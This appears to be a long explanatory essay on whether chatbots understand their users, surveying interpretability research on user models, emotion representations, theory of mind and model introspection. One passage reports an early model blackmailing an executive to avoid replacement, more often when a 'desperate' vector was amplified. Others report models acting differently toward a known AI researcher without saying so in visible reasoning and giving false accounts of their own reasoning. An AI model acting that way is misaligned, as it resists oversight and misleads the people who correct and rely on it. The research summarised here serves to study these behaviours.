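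Queloz and Beckmann discuss a medical example of what this access can show. Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a description of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache, nausea, pain on the upper right of her abdomen and slightly abnormal liver tests. They had the model complete a sentence about which other symptom to ask about. It completed it with "visual disturbances", which a doctor would also ask about, since the woman's symptoms suggest preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy. The researchers traced this answer through features for preeclampsia, which nobody had mentioned. When they suppressed those features, the model's first choice changed to decreased appetite, a sign of a bile duct or gallbladder problem, which the model had also been representing. This suggests that the model didn't produce its original answer just because the words often appear together.

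No one can suppress a doctor's idea of preeclampsia to see what she asks instead, so we have better evidence about how the model reached this answer than we usually have about how a doctor reached hers. But this is only one answer, and the researchers' diagram of the model's steps was an approximation that included parts they couldn't interpret.

We could also have perfect access to a model's numbers and still be far from knowing what it believes. The philosopher David Lewis imagined that we had all the physical facts about a man called Karl and had to work out his beliefs and desires from them. The Decoder's *Philosopher David Chalmers* explains how Chalmers has adapted this task to AI. He would like a log of a system's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record that it wants to win and is 80 per cent confident that a certain queen move will do it. For the alarm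 message, it might record a guess that the user is depressed and the model's confidence in that guess. According to The Decoder, Chalmers thinks that such systems are fully accessible in a way that brains are not, but he finds that each current method captures only some kinds of attitude and that none can keep such a log.

Friedman and Duede doubt that even perfect access to a model's inner states would be enough to show what it believes. They use the philosophers' distinction between believing something and accepting it, which means treating it as settled for some practical purpose. A barrister may accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent without believing it. If a probe found "this user is depressed" in a model's activations, and the reply depended on it, the model might believe it or might only be proceeding as if it were true. To find out, we would also have to look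 at behaviour, to see whether the state persists when the setting changes or more is at stake.

This is a problem for the second premise of the argument from opacity. If Friedman and Duede are right, the difference between understanding and its imitation may lie partly in how a system behaves across many situations, and we can observe some of that behavior. Someone with an ability-based account of understanding would say that the whole difference is observable.

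### A room that anyone can read

The claim that a chatbot is just a Chinese Room has very little to do with the claim that nobody knows what goes on inside it, though people often make the two together. In Searle's thought experiment, the man can read every rule because the rules are in English, and we could look over his shoulder and follow each step from the question to the answer. Nothing in the room is hidden, and Searle still says that nothing in it understands Chinese.

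His verdict on language models would likewise stay the same if we could see everything inside them. If researchers published a complete and readable account of how a model gets from the alarm message to its reply, he could say that they had written out the rule book. The only fact he needs about the model is that it runs a program, and he already knows that.

On Searle's view, opacity helps the case for machine understanding. He thought we could reasonably credit a humanlike robot with a mind, but only until we learned that it ran a formal program.

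Someone who relies on opacity must accept that seeing inside a language model could settle whether it understands, or at least help. But we could only ever find computation there, and Searle denies that any computation is enough for understanding. So anyone who thinks the right findings would show understanding disagrees with him.

A sceptic can consistently hold that Searle is right and that, even if he is wrong, nobody has yet seen enough to credit a model with understanding. But these are separate arguments, and neither supports the other. If Searle's premises hold, opacity is irrelevant, and if they fail, opacity supports only the conclusion that we don't know whether the model understands.

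People who appeal to opacity should decide what they would need to see inside a model, because otherwise they might look inside, find only multiplication and addition, and take that as proof that the model doesn't understand. Agüera y Arcas retells an exchange from the early days of computing, which the historian Jessica Riskin found. Turing suggested that a machine's apparent intelligence would disappear once we could explain its inner workings. The mathematician Max Newman agreed, and compared it to the ancient mosaics of Ravenna, which you might examine so closely that you decided they weren't pictures at all, "just a lot of little coloured stones with cement in between".

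A mosaic is still a picture even though it is made of stones. Likewise, finding arithmetic in a language model doesn't count against understanding, unless Searle is right. But a heap of coloured stones isn't a picture, so we need to say which arrangements of arithmetic would count as understanding. Beckmann and Queloz accept that the discoveries they cite undermine the idea of mere imitation only when combined with a theory of what understanding is. The right findings could persuade someone with a model-based account of understanding, but not someone who thinks it requires experience. If nothing we could find inside a model would change a sceptic's mind, their objection doesn't depend on its opacity.

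### Is it right to suspend judgement?

Of the three conclusions, "nobody can say" is closest to what the premises support. It could mean that nobody knows yet or that nobody could ever know, and the premises support only the first reading, because the third premise describes the state of research, which changes. McClelland sees no sign of a way around the wall he describes, but he won't call it permanent, because scientists have explained many things that once looked impossible to explain. He calls his position "hard-ish" agnosticism.

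McClelland also insists that being agnostic is different from being unsure. People who write about conscious machines often stress their uncertainty and then lean one way or the other. He thinks that for a sophisticated future AI with every known marker of consciousness, the evidence wouldn't justify leaning at all, or any level of confidence. This is more radical than the 50 per cent row in the table. Someone at 50 per cent would accept an even bet and would move to 86 per cent if the model passed the test, whereas McClelland's agnostic assigns no probability and so doesn't fit any row. Worden similarly argues that we can't say how likely his multiplication table is to be correct after testing, because we don't know how likely it was to be correct before.

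McClelland's argument for this is short:

1. We have no deep explanation of consciousness, meaning one that tells us why a process comes with experience instead of happening without any.
2. Without one, we cannot justify a verdict on whether such an AI is conscious.

Therefore, we cannot justify a verdict.

Applying this conclusion to the question of whether a chatbot understands its user would be a mistake. One reason is that McClelland isn't agnostic about current language models. He thinks it is appropriate to deny that they are conscious, because we know enough about how they produce reports of feelings not to trust those reports. His verdict relies on some knowledge of how the models work, which suggests that they aren't opaque in every way that matters.

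His first premise is also specifically about consciousness. If understanding a disease means having an inner model that connects symptoms to causes and controls what one says, the preeclampsia experiment is direct evidence of some of that understanding. Having such a model is all that understanding means in this sense, so there is no unexplained gap like the one between brain activity and experience. Someone who thinks understanding requires experience can accept most of McClelland's agnosticism. For everyone else, whether to suspend judgement depends on the language model and on what it is supposed to understand. For example, I can be confident that a chatbot understands what an alarm clock is for but have no idea whether it has recognised that I am miserable.

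Agnosticism also faces a practical objection, which McClelland takes from the philosopher Jonathan Birch. Lawmakers and others have to act, and they can't work out how from "maybe we'll never know." McClelland replies that we can look for a question we can answer without knowing whether a machine is conscious. We might work out whether its states would be pleasant or unpleasant if it were conscious, and avoid building machines whose states would be either. Similarly, a chatbot's user can decide what to do with a particular piece of its advice without deciding whether it understands them.

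### What a user can do meanwhile

Queloz and Beckmann think that the question of understanding returns when people have to make practical decisions. They imagine a doctor who gets a surprising diagnosis from a model and has to decide whether to trust it. The model might score 95 per cent on a medical benchmark, but another model could get the same score while relying much more on shortcuts. Her patient's case is also unusual, which is why she asked the model. She could check its record on similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on what disease the patient has, which is what she is trying to find out. So she needs to know whether the model has grasped how the disease works or is only repeating medical language, even if she doesn't call the difference "understanding".

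The user who has stopped setting the alarm has the same problem. Suppose a chatbot gives good advice to people who are bored and bad advice to people who are depressed. Its record would be very useful to users who knew whether they were bored or depressed, but those users would have less need to ask the chatbot.

The doctor would like an internal test of the answer in front of her. Queloz and Beckmann think that evidence such as the preeclampsia trace can justify trust in this type of diagnosis for this type of case. Neither the doctor nor the user can produce such a trace, and even a developer couldn't produce one for every message. So for now, ordinary users have to decide how far to rely on a model without the evidence that would help most.

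They can still pay attention to what happens if the advice is wrong. Suppose that it is right 80 per cent of the time and that good advice is worth 10 points. If the user wants help wording an apology to their sister, bad advice might cost 5 points, because they will probably notice that it sounds wrong and rewrite it:

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7

If they want to know whether to stop taking antidepressants, bad advice might cost 100:

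0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12

Whether or not it understands the user, the model is worth consulting about the apology, but its advice about the tablets is not worth following without asking a doctor first. This is Worden's guardrail on a small scale, since the user arranges things so that little depends on what happens inside the network.

The 80 per cent is the weak point, because users don't know whether it applies to them. They can do a little about that. Worden observes that human conversation relies on common ground, the speakers' shared understanding of the world, and doubts that language models represent it in a stable way. So it makes sense for users to ask the chatbot what it is assuming about them and correct it, instead of hoping it has picked up what a friend would know. They can also give it the same problem in a new conversation, with one important fact changed, and see whether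 the advice changes as it should. If it recommends the same morning routine to someone with a new baby and someone with no children at home, it probably isn't using what the user told it.

The user also has one advantage over the doctor, who can't check her patient's disease directly. A user who is asked whether there is nothing to get up for or whether getting up has become hard can think about the last few mornings and may find that one of these is obviously right. If so, the question was worth asking, however the model produced it. The user would have much less reason to accept a diagnosis of depression from the model.

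## What does a model represent about the person it is talking to?

When a user sounds low, a chatbot might ask whether getting up has become hard. It might ask this because it has an internal representation of this particular user, or because the question is a common one to ask anyone who sounds low. Researchers call a language model's internal representation of the person it is talking to a "user model". To count as one, something in the activations has to pass three tests: a probe or similar tool can read information about the user from it, it changes as the conversation does (for example, when the user mentions a new baby), and when researchers alter it, the replies change to match.

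We need all three because a probe can read information that the model never uses, and steering can change behaviour through a pattern that carries little of the information being studied. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) describes such a pattern in a Gemma model. The pattern barely distinguished truthful examples from untruthful ones, ranking the truthful example higher about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Yet pushing the activations along it still changed the model's behaviour. So an edit that makes a chatbot gentler doesn't show that the model had been using the edited pattern to record how the user felt.

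There is good evidence that chatbots have something like a user model for simple traits. *What Kind of User Are You?*, by Chen, Wu and colleagues, reports internal patterns for a user's gender, age, education and socioeconomic status in several chatbots whose weights are public. But knowing only those four things about a person is not enough to know them well.

### A portrait in 128 numbers

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, tried to capture more of what a model represents about its user in ordinary conversation. They studied three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights each. Of their roughly 58,000 conversations, about 27,000 were real chats, and the rest were prompts designed to elicit harmful answers.

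The researchers first asked each model multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user in each conversation, including gender, income, trust in AI and emotional state. The options for emotional state were neutral, stressed, frustrated, angry, sad and excited. After the message about the alarm, a model might give "sad" a probability of 0.6 and "neutral" 0.3. Models can favour an option because of its position in the list, so the researchers rotated the options, varied the wording and averaged the results.

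They then ran two copies of the same model. The first copy processed the conversation, and a small trained component, A, compressed its activations at the last token from 4,096 numbers to 128:

user vector = A × activations

The second copy never received the conversation. It received only a question about the user, while another trained component, B, added the user vector to its activations:

new activations = old activations + B × user vector

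Training adjusted only A and B, and its aim was to make the second copy give the same answers as a copy that had the whole conversation. For each question, the penalty was:

penalty = Σ p ln(p/q)

Here p is the probability the model with the conversation gives an answer, and q is the probability the copy with only the vector gives it. Suppose the model gives "sad" 0.7 and all the other options together 0.3, while the copy gives each 0.5. The penalty is about 0.08, and it would be zero if they agreed. Since the copy had no other information about the user, anything it got right had to come through the vector's 128 numbers.

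The compression lost very little. For Llama-3.1-8B, probes that read the model's judgements from the user vector scored 0.67, compared with 0.70 for probes that used all 4,096 activations and 0.32 for probes trained on random vectors. (The score is F1, averaged so that rare answers count as much as common ones.)

To test whether the vector did anything, the researchers edited it. They could turn "male" into "female", for example, by taking the average vector for users the model judged to be women, subtracting the average for men, and adding the difference to the model's activations through B. They ran 4,300 such tests on each model and counted how often its judgement flipped to the one they were aiming for:

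| Model | Editing the user vector | Editing the raw activations | Random change of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The Llama result is striking, but the comparison with the raw activations slightly favors the user vector, because B had been trained to change the model's answers to these questions and the raw edits had no such training. A fairer comparison keeps the user vector and replaces B with a random component. The trained B did better for 85 of 86 pairs of answers in Llama, 71 in OLMo and 62 in Qwen, so where the information enters the network also matters.

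Editing one attribute in Llama also changed its judgements about the others 37 per cent of the time. Some of this could be sensible, since learning that someone is rich should slightly change our guess about their education. But changes this frequent suggest that the vector doesn't store a user's 13 traits separately.

A model's ordinary replies matter more to a user than its answers to a quiz, but for these replies Holmov and colleagues mostly offer examples. Lowering the user's inferred income led the model to suggest cheaper travel, and other edits changed a story's main character or which film the model recommended. What the model inferred about a user's intentions also affected how readily it refused requests. These examples show that a model's inferences about a user can influence ordinary replies, but not how often they do.

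Earlier studies often planted cues about the user in the text. For comparison, Holmov and colleagues did the same, putting sentences such as "I don't have much money" in front of unrelated tasks. Probes trained on Llama's activations for these sentences scored 0.99 on new examples of the same kind but 0.43 on natural conversations, not far above the 0.34 expected from guessing. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 on those and 0.72 on the planted cues. Part of the gap may arise because the correct answer was what the planted sentence said in one test and the model's own judgement in the other. Still, the gap is a good reason to distrust a probe trained only on explicit statements, since people may not state their situation, or may say they are fine when they aren't.

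### Whom the model takes the user to be

Holmov and colleagues did not know who the users in their conversations were, and didn't need to. They stress that the vector records the model's judgements about the user, which "may be inaccurate or stereotyped". If the model represents a cheerful retired person as sad, a probe that reads "sad" from the vector is working correctly.

The average vector suggests what the models assume by default. In all three models, it described a man from Europe with a middle income, no political leanings, a neutral mood and good intentions, although only the good intentions came with high confidence. Individual users' vectors were very close to this average, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. That leaves roughly a fifth of each vector's squared length for whatever set that user apart (1 − 0.9² = 0.19). OLMo classified 82 per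 cent of users as emotionally neutral. That may be right for people who want help with a spreadsheet, but it could easily misclassify someone who hides a low mood behind "I'm fine".

In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) used real conversations with people who had filled in a survey about themselves, so they could check what a model believed about a user against the user's own answers. They had Llama-3.1-8B write an obituary or an encyclopedia-style summary of the user and noted which gender it chose, rather than asking it directly. They call this choice the model's revealed belief. They also trained a decoder, a second language model that answers questions about the first one's activations.

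The decoder matched the model's revealed belief 73 per cent of the time and the user's actual gender 61 per cent of the time. When asked directly, the model gave the user's actual gender 56 per cent of the time. So the decoder seems to have picked up what the model assumed, including some of its mistakes. Another decoder, described in *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), also recovered user attributes, along with information that models failed to report about themselves.

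A model may not have one settled assumption about its user. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 models to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female, whereas the default user that Holmov and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B was male. Choi and colleagues also mention that a model may assume by default that users are in the United States, while Holmov's default user was European. The two teams used different conversations, which could explain some of the difference. But a person who had formed a view of their conversation partner wouldn't usually change it between a quiz and a story. Perhaps the model forms a new assumption each time, based partly on how the request is worded.

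Some of these assumptions are stereotypes. *System prompts vs partner adaptation in LLMs*, a forum post, cites Neplenbroek and colleagues (2025) as evidence that models build stereotyped pictures of users from implicit cues. A stereotype can be a reasonable first guess. In an example from Choi and colleagues, someone who mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the dollar gets an answer in euros, which is probably what they wanted. Guesses about someone's state of mind are more dangerous. Choi and colleagues warn that a model might infer that a user is paranoid and then reinforce unfounded fears.

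Different models share some of these habits. Holmov and colleagues took user vectors from one model, rotated them to fit another, and read them with probes trained for the second model. In conversations about which the two models disagreed, the probes gave the first model's judgement 53 to 54 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for a random rotation. This similarity doesn't show that both models are getting something right about people, because they learned from similar text and could have picked up the same prejudices.

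A wrong first guess does less harm if the model drops it when the user says something that doesn't fit. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, another forum post, examined how a small Llama model with about 3 billion weights represents a user's age. The represented age changed immediately when the user announced a change, and within one or two turns when a different kind of user took over without announcing it. However, the model was poor at acknowledging the new age or acting on it, so the updated representation was of little use to the user.

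Users would struggle to notice any of this from the conversation. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models tasks unrelated to the user's identity, and told them the user's name and occupation, using 280 people in turn. When the user was a well-known figure in AI, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said it would. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, the drop was 5 points. Claude mentioned the user's identity in its visible reasoning in fewer than 1 per cent of trials. Of 24 models from several developers, 22 were less confident with Askell than with ordinary users. The average shifts are small, and this is evidence about behaviour, not activations, but it shows that a model's replies can depend on who it takes the user to be without any sign of this in its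 visible reasoning.

One remedy is to show users how the model represents them. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes a prototype that used probes to display what a Llama 2 chatbot had inferred about a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Users could also change these entries, so an adult who was getting answers written for a teenager could see why and correct the chatbot's estimate of their age.

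### The user's feelings and the assistant's

Only one of Holmov's 13 attributes concerned how the user felt, and it had six possible values. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, 2026) looked for representations of 171 emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless", in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They work at Anthropic, so they had access to the model's activations.

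They had the model write stories about characters who felt each emotion, using 100 topics and 12 stories per topic, or 1,200 stories per emotion. The model was not allowed to name the emotion or use a close synonym. It had to convey grief, for instance, by what the character did and said. The researchers then fed the stories back through the model and averaged its activations, starting at the fiftieth token, by which point the emotion should have been apparent. For each emotion, they calculated:

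emotion vector = average for that emotion − average across all emotions

If an activation averaged 0.8 in the stories about grief and 0.5 overall, its entry in the grief vector would be 0.3. The researchers also removed patterns that were prominent in emotionally neutral conversations, because those patterns probably had nothing to do with emotion.

The vectors responded to more than emotional words. When a user wrote that their dog had died after fourteen years and that they didn't know what to do with his things, the vector for "sad" was strongly active, though the user named no feeling. In another test, a user reported feeling great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asked for help getting more. Raising the dose from 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000 made the vector for "terrified" much more active.

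In the second example, the user with the overdose felt wonderful, so the terror in the vectors matched the situation, or how someone ought to react to it, rather than the user's mood. Similarly, if researchers found the vector for "worried" active during "I'm fine, I just stopped setting the alarm", they would not know whether the model had inferred that the user was worried or that there was something to worry about.

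Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the model represents the user's emotions separately from the assistant's. They generated conversations in which each party had a randomly chosen emotion, such as an excited user and a melancholy assistant. For each emotion, they computed four vectors, one for each combination of whose emotion it was and who was speaking. The vector for the user's sadness while the user was speaking closely resembled the one for the assistant's sadness while the assistant was speaking. Both were very different from the vectors for the listener's sadness.

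The model represents the two parties' emotions separately, but it has no representation reserved for the user's. Its representations work a bit like the words "I" and "you", which switch referents when the speaker changes. The researchers got the same result when they replaced the user and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2". They think the model learned this in pretraining, from text in which people and characters talk to each other.

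They also found the emotion vectors are mostly local, tracking whichever emotion matters for the next stretch of text. If a story says one friend is calm and another is upset, and later refers to the calm friend as "her", the vector for "calm" becomes active again at "her". The model seems to retrieve the friend's emotion from the earlier text when that emotion becomes relevant.

The researchers looked for a more lasting record of how each character felt. They trained a classifier to choose among 15 emotions, using dialogues that began by describing a character's emotion, which the character sometimes then hid. When the character was hiding the emotion, the classifier was right 76 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing. The opening description had already stated the emotion, however, so this result doesn't show that the classifier could tell how someone who claims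 to be fine really feels. When the researchers ran it on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little to do with emotion, so they concluded that it had probably learned quirks of its training data. They did find a pattern for what they call deflected emotion, as when someone stays outwardly calm in a situation that would make most people angry. Such a pattern might help a model interpret "I'm fine", although the researchers did not test it on messages from real people.

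Steering showed that the emotion vectors affect what the model does. In one test, a user believed that their paintings predicted the future and was scared to paint disasters. Without steering, the model politely suggested counting the paintings that had not come true. When the researchers strengthened the "loving" vector, it replied, "Instead of fearing your gift, perhaps paint with intention." When they weakened that vector, the model rejected the belief more bluntly. In another test, an early version of the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. It did so 22 per cent of the time without steering and 72 per cent when the researchers strengthened the "desperate" vector.

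These effects are large, but they mostly concern the emotional tone of the assistant's own behaviour. To show that the model relies on its representation of the user's sadness, an experiment would have to change that representation alone and get a reply suited to a different mood. The result with the paintings also counts against treating warmth as a sign of insight, because the more loving reply went along with a delusion.

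Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of behaviour that resemble those of a person influenced by an emotion, and they say that these patterns do not imply that the model has any subjective experience.

Other teams have found related representations, which matters because the Anthropic researchers were studying their own company's model, using stories it had written. Sofroniew and colleagues' survey of this work mentions that Tak and colleagues found patterns for the emotions that models infer in characters, and that Zhao and colleagues found a hierarchy of representations of users' emotional states. Reichman and colleagues went further and steered how models perceived emotion in a text, which is closer to the experiment we would need for a user's sadness. Wu and colleagues found emotion features whose arrangement predicted how people rate emotional words in several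 languages. This suggests the models have learned something about how emotions relate to each other, not just a list of sad words in English.

### Keeping track of what others believe

To help a user who has quarrelled with her sister, a chatbot would need to keep the user's view of the quarrel separate from the sister's. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) studied a very simple version of this problem in *Beliefs in Feedback*. They trained small transformers, the type of network that language models use, on sequences produced by two simulated agents. Each agent had a hidden state and responded to the other's last action. The transformers received only the actions and had to predict what came next.

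An ideal observer would keep an estimate of each agent's hidden state and update it after every action. The trained network did almost exactly this. The researchers could read both estimates from its activations with probes, which accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in the ideal observer's estimates. The two estimates occupied separate parts of the activations. When the researchers replaced the estimate for one agent with one from a different sequence, the network's predictions changed about 98 per cent as much as they should have. The replacement worked better for some pairs of agents than for others.

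A network may separate the agents without being instructed to because separate estimates require fewer numbers. Suppose one agent has R hidden states, and the other has S hidden states and X possible actions. A single estimate of the whole system requires R × S × X − 1 numbers, while separate estimates require R + S × X − 2. If R, S and X are all 3, that is 26 numbers compared with 10, and the difference grows quickly with more agents.

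The network's estimates, which Ehrlich and colleagues call "beliefs", are the observer's beliefs about the agents. In the story about John's book, the equivalent would be a good estimate of John's state, which would cover where he thinks the book is only if his state included a belief that could be wrong. These agents were too simple to have such beliefs, and the researchers leave it to later work to look for similar structures in language models trained on ordinary text. They also found that the neat separation can break down when the network receives only a coarse summary of what the agents did, and a chat message is a very coarse summary of what someone has been doing.

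Studies of actual language models get closer to false beliefs. Work by Prakash and colleagues from 2025 suggests that models track characters' beliefs largely by retrieval. When asked what a character believes, the model looks back to the part of the story that settles it. This fits what Sofroniew and colleagues found for emotions. In earlier work, Zhu and colleagues could read the status of a character's belief from a model's activations, and altering those activations changed how well the model did on tests of theory of mind. So at least some correct answers about a character's beliefs depend on an internal representation of those beliefs, and not only on remembering how such stories usually end.

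### Is there anything inside that deserves the word?

The experiments show that Llama-3.1-8B has an internal state that carries information about the user, and that changing this state changes what the model says about them. On a model-based account of understanding, this is the right kind of state to look for. Sceptics sometimes say that nothing inside a language model corresponds to the word "understands". If they mean that models produce replies without representing the user at all, these experiments are good evidence that they are wrong, at least about the models tested.

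This is still far from understanding why someone has stopped setting the alarm. Holmov's attributes are all labels, such as "sad" or "low income", not reasons. Someone who has lost a job and someone with depression could both get the label "sad". In the case of the pregnant woman, researchers traced a model's answer through a representation of the disease that explained her symptoms. None of these studies of users traces a path from what a person wrote, through a representation of why they feel as they do, to the reply.

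A sceptic could also object that if the model reassembles its picture of a person whenever it needs one, the picture is not really of anybody. I don't think this is a strong objection. A doctor with hundreds of patients may remember little about you until she opens your notes, but she can still understand your case well after reading them. It would be worrying if she reached a different view every time she opened the same notes. Holmov and colleagues found some instability of this kind. Across the three models, about a quarter of the reworded or reordered versions of a question got an answer that disagreed with the majority.

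Most of the detailed evidence about how language models represent their users comes from small models, because outside researchers need access to the weights. The largest models might represent their users in more detail and more consistently, but the results from small models are not evidence that they do.

Even a very accurate picture of the user would not show that a chatbot was on the user's side. *Language Models Model Us*, a forum post about how much models can infer from a person's writing, notes that sophisticated deception depends on a strong model of the listener and their beliefs. A con artist may know exactly why someone behaves as they do, which is a kind of understanding, but not the kind people usually hope for when they tell a chatbot how they feel.

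## Can a model report its own inner states?

A chatbot's statement "I understand how you feel" is weak evidence that it does, and so is the more careful statement that it cannot feel as people do but is following closely. The model's training text contains many examples of people saying that they understand, and later training shapes how the assistant describes itself. A company that wanted its product to sound humbler could train the same network to produce denials that it understands anything.

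Models can also be wrong about much simpler facts. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked a version of Google's Gemini to estimate its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly software picks each token. Gemini usually replied, falsely, that it had no such setting. Sometimes it took the question to be about body temperature.

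### When a report counts as introspection

Comșa and Shanahan count a model's statement about itself as introspective if the statement accurately describes an inner state and that state helped cause the statement. They had Gemini write a short poem about elephants and then describe its creative process. Gemini listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and claimed, "I read the poem aloud several times", though it had no way of reading anything aloud. It was most likely imitating how human writers talk about their work.

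Gemini did better when Comșa and Shanahan told it that it had a sampling temperature and asked whether this was high or low. At a low setting, it wrote that its replies had been consistent and not very creative, and correctly estimated that the temperature was low. At a high setting, it gave a garbled answer and denied having a temperature. Comșa and Shanahan call the correct estimate a minimal case of introspection, because the temperature affected Gemini's text, which led to the estimate.

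This seems generous. A stranger could have read the same replies and made the same estimate, just as a friend might tell from your emails that you are tired. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets stricter conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | A report that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is true | "I read the poem aloud several times" |
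| Grounding | A different inner state would have led to a different description | "I am a transformer-based language model", if the model only learned to say so in training |
| Internality | The model does not work out its state from text it has already written | "My temperature is low, because my replies have been consistent" |
| Metacognitive representation | The model registers that it is in the state before or while reporting it | "I am thinking about love", if the state only made "love" the likeliest next word |

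The last condition is the hardest to test, and Lindsey does not claim to have shown directly that any model meets it. Asking a yes-or-no question helps, because an impulse to say "love" could complete the sentence "I am thinking about…" but would not by itself make a model answer "yes" when asked whether it notices an unexpected thought.

Some researchers also require the model to have a kind of access to its own states that outsiders lack. In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) takes the disagreement over definitions as a sign that concepts from human practice do not fit these systems well. Even if that is so, we can test whether a report is accurate and what caused it without agreeing on what to call it.

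### Inserting a concept

To check a model's report of its own state, researchers need to know what state it is in. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, dealt with this by putting the model into a known state. Kim used these experiments against the Chinese Room argument. In them, the model itself has to answer, whereas a natural language autoencoder uses a trained copy of the model.

To make a vector for a concept such as bread, the researcher records the model's activations just before it answers "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average activations for other words. Sofroniew and colleagues made their emotion vectors in much the same way.

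In a new conversation, the researcher tells the model that he can inject "thoughts" into its activations and asks whether it detects one. On some trials, he adds the concept vector at one layer and a chosen strength while the model processes the question and answers.

The model succeeded only if it answered coherently, said there was an injected thought, named the right concept, and reported the thought before using the word for that concept. The last requirement matters because a model could otherwise notice a strange word in its own answer and infer the injected thought from it. In one failure, Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote that its mental state felt like "my typical amphitheaters", and only then said it had detected a thought about amphitheaters.

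Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the layer and injection strength that worked best. In 100 trials with no injection, none of the publicly released models claimed to detect one. This suggests that false alarms are rare, so the successes are unlikely to be lucky guesses. In one failed trial, with "ocean" injected, the model replied that it detected no injected thought and that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed.

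The injection might have made the model more inclined to say yes to any question. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same vectors during unrelated questions that the model normally answered with "no", and the number of yeses didn't rise. The injection might also have made the model more inclined to mention the injected concept, which it could do by claiming to detect a thought. So Lindsey tried a prompt that invited the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The model still detected and named the injected concept 18 per cent of the time. Random vectors had to be much stronger to have any effect, and the model detected only 9 per cent of them.

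Models with only pretraining, and some versions trained to refuse fewer requests, raised many false alarms and did no better overall than guessing. Training that shapes what an assistant says about itself is a good reason to distrust those statements, but some training of this kind may also be necessary for it to report its inner states accurately.

The hint in the prompt also mattered. When the question was just "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of yes answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but only 2 answers out of 50 pointed to the concept. Ordinary chatbot users don't tell the model that a specific thought may have appeared in its activations, so this result is probably closer to what they could expect.

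### Noticing something and knowing what it is

*Latent Introspection* (2026) reports a replication of Lindsey's experiment in Qwen-32B, an open model, and signs of the same ability in two larger ones. The researchers changed the activations only while the model processed the first turn of the conversation, so it had to rely on traces of that change when it answered later. They also examined the probabilities of possible answers, which can reveal a weak signal even when the model answers no.

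The same paper describes a serious criticism from earlier in 2026. Models that pass this kind of test can't reliably tell a change to their activations from a matched change to the text they receive. They may only be detecting that something is unusual, which doesn't mean they can inspect their inner states.

A general alarm could not identify the concept as bread, but the injected vector already makes the word "bread" more likely. The alarm could produce the "yes" and the vector could supply the word, without the model recognising a thought about bread as its own. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) takes a similar position in its title, that what models detect does not depend on what the thought is about. In one of its control conditions, a model reads a transcript of the experiment and judges whether the model in it received an injection. This helps to separate introspection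 from a sensible guess about the situation.

Other follow-up studies also distinguish noticing something from naming it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) scores the two separately, and *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) has the model begin its answer with a 1 or a 2, to say whether it detected anything, before it names a concept. A model that could tell only that something in a user's message was unusual might honestly report "I notice something here" without being able to say whether it was grief or a spelling mistake.

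### The wrong account of a right answer

When asked how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, the Claude 3.5 model described the method children learn at school, which is to add the 6 and the 9, carry the 1, and then add the tens. It had actually combined an estimate with a separately calculated last digit.

This is what we should expect if a model learns to add from sums and learns to explain addition from explanations. Neither kind of text describes how the network adds. The same could happen with the message about the alarm. If the user asked the chatbot why it had asked whether getting up had become hard, it might say it had noticed that the word "just" played the matter down. A counsellor might say the same, and it might be a good reason for asking, but the explanation would not show that the word had influenced the chatbot's reply.

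### The part a model can put into words

In July 2026, a team at Anthropic reported a way to find the inner states that a model can talk about. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how a small change in the activations at one layer affects what the model might say, both immediately and later in the text. They averaged this over a thousand varied prompts:

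J = average of (change in final activations ÷ change in activations at this layer)

Multiplying a set of activations by J, and then by the weights that normally turn the final activations into word scores, gives a list of words the model is disposed to say at some point. The averaging helps separate concepts the model could talk about in many situations from ones that only affect the next word in a particular text. The researchers call the patterns they found the J-space because J is a Jacobian.

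Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, "soccer" ranked high among the patterns in its internal state. When the researchers replaced the pattern for soccer with an equally strong one for rugby, the model said it had been thinking of rugby. Across many categories, such a swap put the new word among the model's five most likely answers 88 per cent of the time.

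As Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, it is not surprising that patterns chosen for their influence on words can change words. They therefore took ordinary concept vectors like Lindsey's and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder outside it. The inside part typically accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of a vector's variance. Yet when they scaled both parts to the same size and repeated the swap, it succeeded 59 per cent of the time with the inside part and 5 per cent with the remainder. When they also prevented the remainder from changing the J-space indirectly, its effect disappeared.

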